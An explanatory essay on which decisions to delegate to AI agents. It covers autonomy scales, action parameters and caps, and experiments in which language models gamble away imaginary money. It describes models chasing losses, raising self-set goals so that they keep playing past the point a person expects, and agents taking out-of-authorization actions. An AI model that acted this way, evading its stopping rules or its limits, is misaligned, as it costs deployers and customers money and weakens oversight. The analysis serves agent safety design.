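# Which decisions to hand to an AI agent: amount, timing, target, goal and stopping

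## Levels of autonomy and the separate decisions inside them

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions as well as write text. It may search the web, edit files on a computer, answer a customer or pay a bill. Researchers have not agreed on a much tighter definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that even two leading companies stress different things. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A system could fit one description and not the other, because OpenAI's is about working without a person and Anthropic's is about the model choosing the steps.

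A language model on its own only produces text. The scaffold is the software around the model that turns this text into action by giving the model tools, permissions, limits and a loop to run in. In a typical loop, the scaffold sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, such as a request to look up an order. The scaffold checks the call against the permissions, runs it, and sends the result back to the model, which replies with its next call. The loop ends when the model makes no further call or the scaffold ends the run.

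Every action therefore passes through software controlled by the deployer (the person or company that puts the agent to work), who can fix parts of the action there. A refund tool can let the model choose both the customer and the amount, or it can let the model choose only the customer and pay everyone $20. The $20 tool gives the agent partial autonomy, meaning that the agent chooses some parts of the action and a person, or a rule that a person wrote, fixes the rest.

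Most writing on autonomy gives the whole system a single level of autonomy, based on how much it does without a person, rather than rating each decision separately.

### Three scales

The best-known ranking of autonomy levels comes from a study of underwater robots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined how an operator at the surface could share control of a remote vehicle and its arms with a computer, and it set out ten levels of sharing. At the lowest level, the person makes all the decisions. As the levels rise, the computer first offers options, then recommends one, then carries it out if the person agrees, then carries it out unless the person objects in time. At levels seven, eight and nine, the computer does the whole job, and the only difference is whether it reports afterwards always, on request, or when it sees fit. At level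 ten, the computer decides whether to do the job at all and whether to tell anyone. The scale therefore ranks two things at once, who acts and who is told about it.

Drivers are more likely to know the six levels of J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation from SAE International, a professional body for vehicle engineers. SAE reworded the short descriptions in September 2026 in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026). Level 0 is no automation. At Level 1 the system supports the driver with steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both; at either level, the driver has to supervise continually. At Level 3 the system does the driving under defined conditions, and a human takes over after an alert or an evident malfunction. At Level 4 the system still drives only under limited conditions, but no human needs to step in to reduce risk. At Level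 5 it can drive in all conditions in which people can. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can be at Level 2 on a motorway and Level 0 ten minutes later.

For AI agents the most developed scale comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, who define autonomy as the extent to which designers mean an agent to operate without user involvement. They name each of their five levels after the part left to the user:

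- **Operator.** The user plans and drives the work, and the agent helps when asked.
- **Collaborator.** Both plan and both work, and the user can edit the agent's output or take over.
- **Consultant.** The agent leads. It asks for preferences and direction, and the user can pause it or request changes but may have no way to take over.
- **Approver.** The agent comes to the user only when it hits a blocker or wants a signature on a consequential action.
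- **Observer.** The user can read the log and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

To show that the level of autonomy is a design choice, Feng and colleagues describe one imaginary agent at all five levels. The model, the tools, the computer and the request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) stay the same, and only the user's part changes. They did not test this thought experiment with users, but it establishes that a very capable agent can operate at a low level of autonomy if its designers make it ask before every step.

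They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has high autonomy and low agency.

### The decisions underneath a level

Each of the six levels in SAE International's *J3016* (2016) stands for certain combinations of more specific items. *J3016* distinguishes steering from controlling speed, and both from noticing and responding to objects and events on the road. Another item is the fallback, meaning who drives or brings the car to a safe state when something fails or when the car leaves the conditions its designers intended. Those conditions, such as the type of road and the weather, are also a separate item.

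An SAE level doesn't specify every decision that the driver hands over. Adaptive cruise control sets the speed and leaves the steering to the driver, while a lane-centring feature used alone steers and leaves the speed to the driver. Both are Level 1, because SAE's description of that level joins steering and speed with "or". SAE also leaves out the strategic side of driving, which it describes as whether, when and where to travel, so a Level 5 taxi that goes only where its passenger says is still a Level 5 taxi. Choosing when to switch the system on and off is another separate decision. In the list of roles reproduced in *Level of Driving Automation*, the driver makes that choice at Level 2, while the system controls the steering and the speed.

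Sheridan himself helped to replace the single ten-level ladder with a separate level for each stage of a task. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) asked which functions of a system designers should automate and how far. They divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic. Suppose a shop's refund software automatically pulls up the order history and estimates whether the complaint is genuine, leaves the decision to a clerk, and sends the payment by itself once the clerk has decided. Automation is high at every stage except choosing the action. Averaging the four levels would hide the fact that a human made the decision, which might be the one fact a customer cares about. Experimenters have since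 used the model by automating one stage at a time.

Four stages are still too coarse for delegating decisions to AI agents. For example, an agent that handles refunds must decide whom to refund, how much and when, and all three decisions fall within the single stage of choosing an action.

In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) keep the five user roles for autonomy and add a second axis with five levels of agency. These range from an agent that only reasons over the text it receives to one that makes changes that are hard to undo, such as final submissions and payments. They rightly insist that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who authorised it. The two axes let them describe a useful arrangement that a single axis would blur, in which an agent scans new legislation around the clock without supervision but can only read, not write to an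 official record. However, their agency axis does not distinguish a $5 payment from a $5,000 payment, or a payment to the right customer from a payment to a stranger.

### The argument over a single level

People keep using single levels because they are easy to say, which is what SAE wanted. One of the guiding principles in SAE International's *J3016* (2018) was that it should be useful in law, the media and public discourse as well as in engineering. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for it, told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that the scheme is a convention that could have been different, and that its critics could not make their arguments without the vocabulary it gave them. SAE's ten-year retrospective, *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), also credits the standard with giving the field common terms.

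The US Department of Transportation also used the six levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, according to Truckinginfo's *SAE International Clarifies Levels of Driving Automation in New Chart*. For drivers, the step from Level 2 to Level 3 determines whether they have to watch the road, a question with only a couple of possible answers.

Feng and colleagues would like a similar "autonomy certificate" for agents. A developer would submit an agent to an outside body with an argument that it behaves at a given level and no higher. The body would test this, and other developers and agents could then read the certificate. But the certificate would hold only for a particular model, set of tools and environment, so a developer who added a tool that can change a database would have to renew it. Feng and colleagues also concede that the level can mislead about risk. An approver-level agent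 that can make money after one click from its user is about as risky as an observer-level agent that makes money without the click.

In the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a panel advising the Pentagon reviewed many military-funded studies of levels of autonomy. It called the levels "counter-productive" and recommended that the department abandon them. The panel objected that levels direct attention to the machine rather than to how person and machine divide the work, and that they imply a vehicle runs at one level for a whole mission. It did not object to autonomy itself, which it thought the military underused. In practice, many functions run at the same time, each with its own division of labour. A drone that holds its course automatically while a person decides what its camera is looking at is operating at two levels at once. The panel wanted designers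 to allocate each function explicitly and to let the allocation change between phases of a mission.

The panel also blamed levels for brittle designs that needed extra staff to work around them. Its evidence for this is weaker, because it relied on briefings, programme reviews and its members' judgment, and did not compare projects that used levels with projects that did not.

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) responds to the panel and largely agrees with it, so it hardly counts as independent support. It adds a distinction between two meanings of "autonomy": self-sufficiency, which is what a machine can manage without help, and self-directedness, which is how free it is from outside control. The early Mars rovers could do more than NASA let them, but engineers micromanaged them because failure would have cost so much. A single scale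 can't represent a machine that is high on one and low on the other. This objection doesn't apply to Feng and colleagues' levels, which measure only freedom from the user and leave out capability. But Bradshaw and colleagues also object that levels "aren't consistently ordinal", meaning it is not always clear which of two actions is the higher one, and that problem does affect Feng and colleagues' levels.

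Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the stages model against the researcher David Kaber's doubts about its use in design. He argued that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the model could address some of those doubts.

Much of this disagreement is about what levels are for. They work tolerably well as labels that show a driver or a regulator whether a human must pay attention. SAE does not offer them as more than that, and states that J3016 is not a safety standard. But someone deciding what to let an agent do needs a list of decisions. The Defense Science Board moved in that direction in a 2016 study. As quoted by Cougaar Software, a contractor, the study defines autonomy as the result of delegating a decision to an authorised entity.

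### The parameters of an action

An online shop might give an agent a queue of complaints and a tool for sending refunds. Each refund involves several decisions, called parameters here, and the shop can fix each one itself or leave it to the agent. Six of these parameters matter most.

| Parameter | What it settles | The shop fixes it | The agent chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The outcome aimed at | Settle valid complaints under the refund policy | The agent decides whether to pursue fewer complaints, lower costs or repeat business |
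| Target | The thing or person acted on | Staff name the customer and the order | The agent picks customers from all recent orders |
| Amount | How large the action is | Every refund is $20 | Any sum up to the price paid |
| Timing | When an action happens and how fast actions follow one another | Refunds go out at 5 p.m., after staff have had the day to object | The agent pays the moment it decides |
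| Revision | The freedom to choose a parameter again after seeing the result of the last action | One offer per customer, then staff take over | The agent raises its offer when the customer refuses |
| Stopping rule | The condition that ends a run, and who judges that it holds | The scaffold counts to 40 refunds and ends the run | The agent ends the run when it judges that customers are satisfied |

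Something to achieve, such as a sales target, is called a "goal" here, not a "target". "Amount" includes sums of money, the dose of a drug, the size of a stake or an order, and the number of files an agent deletes at once.

Revision is the easiest decision to overlook because it looks like ordinary persistence. Suppose the agent offers a customer $20, then raises the offer to $35 and then $50 as the customer keeps refusing. The shop delegated the choice of amount each time, but the agent could raise its offer after a refusal only because it could also revise its earlier decision. Customers may well notice that refusing gets them a higher offer. Revision also matters when nobody is bargaining. If the payment system is slow to confirm a refund and the agent tries again, the customer may get the money twice.

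A stopping rule involves two decisions, what the stopping condition is and whether it has been met, and a deployer can make the first while unintentionally delegating the second. A shop that tells its agent to stop when a complaint is resolved has done this if the agent decides whether the complaint counts as resolved.

Fixing one parameter can also change the risks of delegating another. An agent that can choose how much to give customers has a reason to be generous if its fixed goal is to clear the queue quickly. If its goal is instead to keep costs down, the risk is that customers who deserved $80 will get $10.

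How the shop withholds a parameter also matters. It can write "never refund more than $20" in the agent's instructions, or it can build a refund tool with no field for the amount. Only the written limit depends on the model reading it correctly and following it every time. If the limit exists only in the instructions, the agent can still take an out-of-authorization action, meaning one that the user's instruction didn't permit, whether or not it does harm. For example, if staff told the agent to deal only with the queue and it refunds a customer who never complained, the refund is out of authorization even if the customer had a defective kettle and was happy with the refund.

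Approval, in which a person or checker consents to a single action before it runs, falls between fixing a parameter and delegating it. An approval in principle covers every parameter of the action, but in practice it covers only those the approver looks at. A clerk who checks that the sum is reasonable but skims past the recipient's name has delegated the target, whatever the official procedure is. Feng and colleagues list this kind of rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of their approver level. Who initiates the approval also matters. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, a pause at a set step regardless of how the work is going, from an escalation, where the agent judges that it should stop and ask. With escalation, the agent also decides when to involve a person. Coding products now offer versions of these choices as permission settings.

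### Designs that no scale can rank

Two versions of the shop make Bradshaw's remark about ordering more precise. In one, staff choose the customers and the agent chooses the refund amounts. In the other, the agent chooses the customers and every refund is $20. The versions are otherwise the same, and it isn't clear which agent has more autonomy.

Neither version has everything the other has. The five user roles do not help rank them either, because in both versions the staff decide one thing in advance and then only watch.

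More generally, each design can be described by the set of parameters it delegates. One design clearly gives the agent more than another if its set contains all of the other's parameters and at least one more. Six parameters give 2⁶ = 64 possible sets and 2,016 pairs of sets. In 665 of those pairs, one set contains the other (3⁶ ways of fitting one set inside another, minus the 64 cases where the two are identical). The remaining 1,351 pairs, about two-thirds, cannot be ranked this way. That share is only a rough guide because it assumes that a deployer delegates each parameter wholly or not at all and that every combination makes sense. Some pairs would still be impossible to rank if partial delegation were allowed.

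One could still force a ranking of the two designs, for instance by counting the delegated parameters or by comparing how much money each design could lose. They tie on the count. Possible losses do separate them, but the order depends on the shop. Suppose that in the design where staff choose the customers, they choose 50 a day, and the agent may refund up to the full price. In the design where the agent chooses the customers, it may pick anyone who ordered that day.

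| Shop | Most the agent can pay out in a day if it sets the amounts | Most it can pay out in a day if it picks the customers |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture: 100 orders a day at $2,000 | $100,000 | $2,000 |
| Phone cases: 20,000 orders a day at $25 | $1,250 | $400,000 |

For the furniture shop, letting the agent set the amounts is fifty times worse, but for the phone-case shop it is by far the safer option. A ranking by possible loss is sensible for one shop on one day, and a deployer should probably make one. But it ranks deployments, so nobody could assign it to the agent as a level and expect it to hold at the next shop.

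### Caps on one action and caps on the total

To let an agent choose an amount without giving it full control, deployers usually set a cap, which is a fixed upper limit. A cap can apply to a single action or to the total, and deployers sometimes set one kind believing they have set the other.

Suppose the shop caps each refund at $50. The agent could still pay out $10,000 in 200 refunds, because the cap doesn't limit the number of refunds. That number depends on the timing and the stopping rule. An agent that can send one refund a minute, for example, can send 1,440 a day. If the shop limits neither the timing nor when the agent stops, the total has no limit. The agent could also pay one customer $300 in six refunds of $50, unless the shop caps the total per customer.

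A cap on the total closes that gap but doesn't limit the size of each refund. If the only limit is $2,000 for the whole run, the agent can give all of it to the first customer in the queue. When both caps are in place, the agent has to issue at least 40 refunds to use up the money, which gives staff some time to notice.

How well a cap limits total spending depends on how the spending is counted. A cap of $2,000 a day still allows $60,000 over thirty days. Two copies of the agent that each keep their own count can spend $4,000 a day between them. The scaffold also has to add each refund to the running total before it checks the next. Otherwise, if the total is $1,950 and the agent requests ten $50 refunds at once, the scaffold could compare each one with $1,950 and approve them all, bringing the total to $2,450.

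Caps also don't restrict the agent's choice of target. Forty refunds of $50 to forty people who never bought anything would reach both limits without exceeding either.

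## Slot-machine experiments: who sets the stake and the goal

When an agent overspends, it is hard to tell whether letting it choose the amount was the cause, because deployments usually differ in many other ways too. For a cleaner comparison, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six language models play a slot machine with imaginary money, and changed who set the stake while keeping the odds the same. The figures in their November 2026 revision supersede those in the 2025 draft. "Addiction" in the title refers only to behaviour that resembles the clinical signs of problem gambling.

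### The game

Each model began with $100. Every round, the prompt showed the model its balance and past results, and the model either bet or stopped playing. A bet had a 30% chance of paying back three times the stake and a 70% chance of paying nothing. A dollar staked therefore returns 90 cents on average (0.3 × 3 = 0.9), so the best decision is to stop before the first bet.

In half of the games, the experimenters fixed the stake at $10. In the other half, the model could stake anything from $5 to its whole balance each round. These games therefore delegated two decisions at once, how much to stake and whether to change the stake between rounds. The model decided when to stop in both halves.

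Lee and colleagues also varied the prompt by including or omitting each of five lines: a request that the model set its own goal, an instruction to maximise its reward, a hint at a hidden pattern, the payout, and the win rate. Each model played all 32 combinations 50 times with a fixed stake and 50 times with a free one, for a total of 3,200 games per model.

Depending on the model, 0% to 3.1% of games ended in bankruptcy (a balance of zero) when the stake was fixed, compared with 5.4% to 72.3% when the model chose the stake.

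| Model | Bankrupt, $10 stakes | Bankrupt, free stakes | Rounds per game, $10 stakes | Rounds per game, free stakes | Average free stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 | $23.50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 | $10.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 | $44.80 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 | $17.60 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 | $20.00 |
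| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 | $23.80 |

A model loses an average of ten cents per dollar staked, however it divides up its bets, so its expected loss depends only on the total it stakes. When the stake was fixed, Claude-3.5-Haiku bet a total of $51.49 per game and lost $4.90, compared with an expected loss of about $5. When it could choose its stakes, it bet $483.12 per game and lost $51.77, compared with an expected loss of about $48. The total bet can exceed the starting $100 because winnings can be bet again.

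When Claude could choose its stake, it put 9.4 times as much money into the same bad bet. Its average stake was 1.8 times as large and it played 5.3 times as many rounds, so the extra rounds account for most of the increase. They also account for most of it in GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and LLaMA. Gemini-2.5-Flash is the clearest exception, because with free stakes it played fewer rounds and bet far more each time. It also lost $27.00 per game, compared with the $17.67 expected from its total stakes. The difference is probably due to chance, since a few very large bets weigh heavily on its average.

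Bankruptcy rates overstate the effect of free choice in this first comparison. A model betting a fixed $10 needs at least ten rounds to lose $100, and the average fixed-stake game ended sooner. A model that sets its own stakes can lose everything on the first spin, as Gemini did in 320 of its 769 bankruptcies. The rules therefore explain some of the gap between Gemini's bankruptcy rates of 3.1% with fixed stakes and 48.1% with free stakes.

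### The same cap for both groups

To deal with this, Lee and colleagues gave both groups the same maximum bet. In the fixed-stake games the model had to bet the maximum every time, while in the free-stake games it could bet any amount up to it. If large bets were the whole problem, the fixed-stake group should now do worse.

It did better. The table shows the share of games that ended in bankruptcy, first with the stake fixed at the cap, then with a free choice of stake below it. Each percentage comes from 50 games, and the prompt contained all five optional lines.

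| Model | $10 cap | $30 cap | $50 cap | $70 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% → 2% | 0% → 20% | 4% → 26% | 0% → 40% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% → 12% | 2% → 40% | 30% → 56% | 2% → 56% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8% → 16% | 12% → 66% | 66% → 84% | 20% → 62% |
| Average gap, in percentage points | 7.3 | 37.3 | 22.0 | 45.3 |

The models with free choice did this while betting less per round. With a $70 cap, GPT-4o-mini staked $20.80 on average.

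The fixed stake seems to have made the models less likely to bet. When GPT-4o-mini could only bet $70 or stop, it played in just 18 of 50 games and never bet again after a first loss. When it could choose the stake, it played in all 50 and always bet again. Gemini's fixed-stake games show the same link between betting again and going bankrupt. At $50, it bet again after a first loss in 96% of games and went bankrupt in 66%. At the larger stake of $70, it bet again in only 57% and went bankrupt in only 20%.

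Gemini at the $70 cap is also the best check on whether free choice matters once a model has decided to play, because it played all 50 games in both groups. With free choice, its bankruptcy rate rose from 20% to 62%, but the total staked rose only from $188 to $282 per game, which raised the expected loss from about $19 to about $28. Free choice did harm here, but less than the tripling of bankruptcies suggests, because a model that loses one $70 bet and stops with $30 doesn't count as bankrupt.

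Lee and colleagues also compared the groups at equal total stakes. By the time total stakes in a game reached $100, bankruptcy was more common with free stakes in all four comparisons, by 3.7 to 14 percentage points. They chose the thresholds after seeing the runs, and none of these gaps is convincing alone, so the evidence is that all four are in the same direction.

The results also depend heavily on the prompt. Without the five optional lines, the two GPT models never went bankrupt at any cap, even when they chose their own stakes, and Gemini did slightly better with free stakes at two of the four caps. In a larger run on GPT-4o-mini, with 1,600 games in each group, the gap was 11 to 18 points for caps of $30 and above, well below the 20 to 40 points in the table.

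### Choosing once and choosing every round

The free-stake games let models both choose an amount and change it later. Lee and colleagues separated these freedoms in a test on LLaMA-3.1-8B, adding one at a time. The last column shows the average stake multiplied by the number of rounds.

| Who sets the stake | Bankrupt | Bet again after a first loss | Average stake | Rounds per game | Staked per game |
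|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenters fix it at $70 | 2% | 18% | $67.80 | 1.0 | about $70 |
| Model names it once, up to $70 | 5% | 45% | $36.60 | 1.9 | about $70 |
| Model revises it every round, up to $70 | 85% | 100% | $30.90 | 15.9 | about $490 |
| Model revises it every round, up to $100 | 80% | 100% | $31.10 | 15.1 | about $470 |

Letting the model choose its bet amount only once made almost no difference. It bet about half as much but played about twice as long, so the money at risk stayed the same. Letting it revise the amount multiplied the money at risk by seven and raised the bankruptcy rate from 5% to 85%. Raising the cap to $100 had no further effect, and the small drop to 80% is within chance for 100 games.

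Permission to bet less ruined more players, probably because it removed the moments at which the model would have quit. A model with a fixed $70 stake that loses once has $30 left, and under the rules of this test its next bet would have been all of it. LLaMA usually declined that bet. When the model could revise its stake, it could always find one small enough to look reasonable, and a long series of such bets in a losing game ends at zero. If this is right, letting the model revise its stake also changed how it used its power to stop, although the stopping rule stayed the same.

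This is the study's cleanest evidence that one delegated parameter caused the harm, but it comes from only one model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, which also had the largest gap in the main experiment. The other five models might show the same jump at a lower level, or might split the harm differently between the two freedoms. For example, Gemini's habit of betting everything on the first spin has nothing to do with revision.

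### What models do after a loss

A gambler who raises the stake to win back lost money is chasing losses. This is hard to measure by the share of the balance staked, because that share rises after a loss even if the stake stays the same. A model that stakes $20 out of $100, loses, and stakes $20 again has gone from risking 20% of its balance to risking 25%.

The fixed-stake games show how large that automatic rise is. In LLaMA's games, the share of the balance at stake tended to grow from round to round in both groups, but the average correlation was 0.44 when LLaMA chose the stake and 0.11 when the stake was fixed. LLaMA therefore escalated more than the automatic rise alone would produce.

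The models' written reasoning fits this. In five of the six models, phrases about recovering losses became more common when they could choose their own stakes. In one game, Claude-3.5-Haiku wrote that "even occasional wins can quickly recover losses". The phrase counts are weaker evidence because they come from keyword searches that no human raters checked. Some models raised their bets mainly after wins, so chasing losses is only part of the behaviour.

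Lee and colleagues also found that the internal activations of LLaMA and Gemma weakly predicted how aggressively each model would bet. Adding a pattern built from a model's own bold bets to those activations raised its stakes, and the effect was clearer in Gemma.

AI agents do not always make bad decisions when they revise a choice after bad news. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini on a classic experiment from management research. In the experiment, an executive gives $10 million to one of a company's two divisions, learns how both did over the next five years, and then divides another $20 million between them. People tend to keep funding a failing division, especially if they chose it themselves.

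When o4-mini decided alone, it gave its original choice less money after bad results ($4.65 million on average) than after good ones ($14.41 million). It gave slightly more, $5.18 million, to a predecessor's failed choice than to its own.

Past results were useful evidence in that task, because a division that has declined for five years may well decline further, whereas the slot machine's past results don't help predict the next spin. The executive also revised the decision only once, while LLaMA had about sixteen chances per game. Still, the finding rules out the simple claim that language models keep putting money into losing investments whenever they can.

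Barkett and colleagues could also make the model escalate again. When two copies of the model discussed the decision as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one copy only advised the other. In another version, when the prompt cast the model as a finance chief with a divorce, a child's tuition to pay and stock options tied to the failing division, the model put an average of 69% of a $50 million budget into that division.

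### Goals that the models set for themselves

Lee and colleagues tested self-set goals in a separate investment game. Each round, the model could take its money and leave, or choose one of three gambles. In the version for the two open-weight models (LLaMA and Gemma, whose weights anyone can download), the gambles were a 50% chance of 1.8 times the investment, a 25% chance of 3.6 times, and a 10% chance of 9 times. All three lose 10% on average and differ only in how much the result varies. Half of the prompts included an instruction to set a goal in dollars, and the next round's prompt repeated that goal.

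Setting a goal raised the average bankruptcy rate across the six models from about 19% to 36%. The closed models accounted for nearly all of the rise. GPT-4o-mini went from 16.1% to 49.5%, and GPT-4.1-mini from 5.9% to 33.2%. LLaMA's rate rose by less than four percentage points, and Gemma's hardly rose at all.

Telling the model to maximise its reward had little effect on bankruptcy compared with letting it set its own goal. In the Claude and Gemini games, bankruptcy was 34.2% with the plain prompt, 38.5% with the instruction to maximise reward and 52.8% with a self-set goal. In the slot-machine game, however, the instruction to maximise reward also raised bankruptcy, so the contrast may not hold outside the investment task.

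The closed models also raised their goals during play in roughly a third of the games in which they had set one. This strict count includes only sums that the model explicitly called a goal or said it was aiming for. In one game, GPT-4o-mini doubled its money to $200 and then set a goal of at least $500, as "a substantial buffer for future rounds". A person waiting for the agent to reach its goal and stop would not have seen it do so.

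A goal can ruin even a gambler who plays well. If a player starts a losing game with $100 and stops only at $200 or zero, the average final balance cannot be above $100, so the player reaches $200 at most half of the time and otherwise goes bankrupt. In general, the chance of getting from a balance b to a goal g in a losing game is at most b/g. GPT-4o-mini, with $200 and a new goal of $500, had at most a 40% chance of reaching it.

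When given a goal, the models chose the most variable gamble more often, by 11 percentage points on average. Gambling theory also gives reason to doubt that this was reckless, because large risks can be the right way to pursue a goal in a losing game. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* recounts the proof by the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage that "bold play" gives the best chance of reaching the goal. The player bets just enough to reach it in one win, or everything if they have too little to do that. When the odds favour the player, the smallest possible bets are best, according to *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* (2011).

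On the slot machine with no cap, bold play gets a player from $100 to $200 about 45% of the time. Betting $10 at a time succeeds about 25% of the time, because more money passes through the machine on the way. The theorem means that taking bigger risks once there is a goal isn't irrational in itself, but it can fail when bets are capped, so it doesn't prove that the models chose well in the investment game. Their mistake was adopting a goal, since without one they could stop at any time.

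The self-set goal seems to have been harmful because it replaced the stopping rule. Claude-3.5-Haiku, down to $66 in round 10 of one game, wrote, "I want to reach at least $100 by the end of the game." The goal gave it a reason to keep playing that it would not otherwise have had.

Lee and colleagues compared a self-set goal with no goal, but never with a goal set by a person, such as "reach $150". A person's goal might keep a model playing just as long. The results show that letting these models choose a dollar goal was harmful, but not that the harm came from the model choosing it rather than a person. The exception is when models raised their goals, which they could do only because they were free to change them.

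There is some evidence that a person's wording can do similar damage. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had GPT-4.1 play slot machines as different characters, choosing its own stakes. As a rich person with $10,000 and an instruction to preserve wealth, it played 1.1 rounds on average. As a poor person with $50 and an instruction to take calculated risks, it played 37.4 rounds out of a possible 50. The experimenter wrote both goals but changed the character and the balance along with them, so the experiment can't show which of the three led the model to play longer.

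### The cap mattered more than the delegation

In the investment game, the strongest influence on bankruptcy was the stake cap, which the experimenters chose. Raising it from $10 to $70 increased bankruptcy in the fixed-stake games from 5.8% to 46.5%, or about 41 points. Letting the model set its own goal increased bankruptcy by 17 points. Letting it choose its stake below the same cap mostly made the games longer, without a sharp rise in bankruptcy.

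The same researchers gave largely the same models a similar freedom in a second losing game, an investment game, and the large effect of letting models choose their stakes did not reappear. This weakens any general rule drawn from the slot machine. One possible reason for the difference is that the investment game let models take large risks even with a fixed stake, by picking the 10% gamble. The open-weight models provide little evidence on this, because they placed a bet in few of their fixed-stake investment games.

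Fixing the amount offers no protection if the amount is too large, which a deployer could easily miss by looking only at the slot-machine figures. A shop that fixes every refund at $500 will lose more than a shop whose agent can choose any amount up to $20.

Every bet in these experiments also lost money on average, which biases the comparison against letting the model choose its stake. The best stake was zero, so a model could not use that freedom to do better than not betting. The experiments can show how much harm results from letting an agent set the amount when it should not act at all, but not what happens when the right amount is positive and varies from case to case, as it does for a refund or a dose of insulin.

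Giving the models more information reduced bankruptcy, but more for some models than others. Among prompts with the same number of optional lines, stating the win rate and the payout lowered bankruptcy by 5 to 8 points. Lee and colleagues also tested an instruction stating that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is best. When the models could choose their stakes up to $70, this instruction cut bankruptcy from 32% to 2% for Gemini and from 15% to zero for Gemma, but only from 82% to 47% for LLaMA. With the stake fixed at $70, LLaMA went bankrupt in 6% or 7% of games with or without the instruction, so a limit set outside the prompt was far more reliable for LLaMA than advice within it.

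When the models could choose their own stakes, the average bankruptcy rate across four of them rose from 11.5% when the prompt had none of the optional lines to 59% when it had all five.

### Newer models

All six models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and most are the small, cheap versions in their families. Some of them seem to gamble unusually readily. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), nine models chose between a sure sum and a gamble, and their choices mostly tracked the average payoff. But when the gamble was the worse option, GPT-4o-mini still took it on 53.6% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger and later model than the Claude in the slot-machine study, did so on 10.8%.

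Newer models are not always more cautious, however. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 gambled more often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o more often than GPT-4, when the choice was between a sure loss and a chance of a larger one.

No one appears to have repeated the comparison of fixed and free stakes on the leading models of 2026. The closest test is *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which gave five leading models of early 2026 a bankroll of £100,000 (after rescaling) to bet with over the 2023–24 English Premier League season. The models had years of match data, built their own forecasts and chose every stake. They had to place at least one bet on each matchday, but it could be a penny.

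Each model played the season five times, and all five models lost money on average. GPT-5.4 lost 7.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 11.2%, while Kimi K2.5 lost 89.6%. Six of the 25 runs ended with no money left. The models lost mainly because their probabilities were less accurate than the bookmakers'. The bookmakers' margin of about 5% also made winning harder.

In some runs, the way the model set its stakes made its losses worse. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct formula for sizing its bets but never managed to use it. In one run it accidentally put 98% of its remaining money, about £114,000, on a single match between Burnley and Luton. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were the only models that never went broke, and both used systematic rules for their stakes.

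These two also made the most sensible revisions. One Claude run cut its stakes after a series of losses. One GPT-5.4 run concluded that it could not beat the bookmakers and bet pennies for the rest of the season, the closest the rules allowed to quitting. Across all the models, runs that kept adapting to new results lost 11.1% on average and runs that never adapted lost 70%. Stronger models adapted more, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adapting, and Grady and colleagues had no group with fixed stakes. Still, LLaMA showed the opposite pattern at the slot machine.

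Limits on the stakes may help curb revision. Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* that their company's trading agents did not take more risk after losses when every trade had a preset exit price and the number of open positions was capped. Most of those trades were simulated, and the company did not run the agents without the limits.

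The Kelly criterion, the formula that Kimi failed to use, shows why a good bettor needs to be able to change the stake between bets. It gives the share of a bankroll to stake for the fastest long-run growth. For a bet that wins with probability p and pays a profit of r times the stake, the share is (rp − (1 − p))/r. For the slot machine, p is 0.3 and r is 2, so the share is −5% and the best stake is zero. If the chance of winning were 40%, the share would be 10%. With a $100 bankroll, the best stake would then be $10 at the start, $9 after one loss and $12 after one win. A player who has a fixed stake or names the stake only once cannot follow that rule.

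## Automated insulin delivery: handing over the dose

The best stake at the slot machine was always zero, but people with type 1 diabetes need some insulin at every hour of the day. They produce none of their own, and the amount they need changes with food, exercise and illness. Too little insulin leaves their blood sugar (glucose) high, which damages small blood vessels over the years and can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Too much causes low glucose (hypoglycaemia), which in severe cases leads to confusion, seizures or unconsciousness. Many patients now let a machine set much of the dose, and researchers have tested these machines in randomised trials.

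### The control loop

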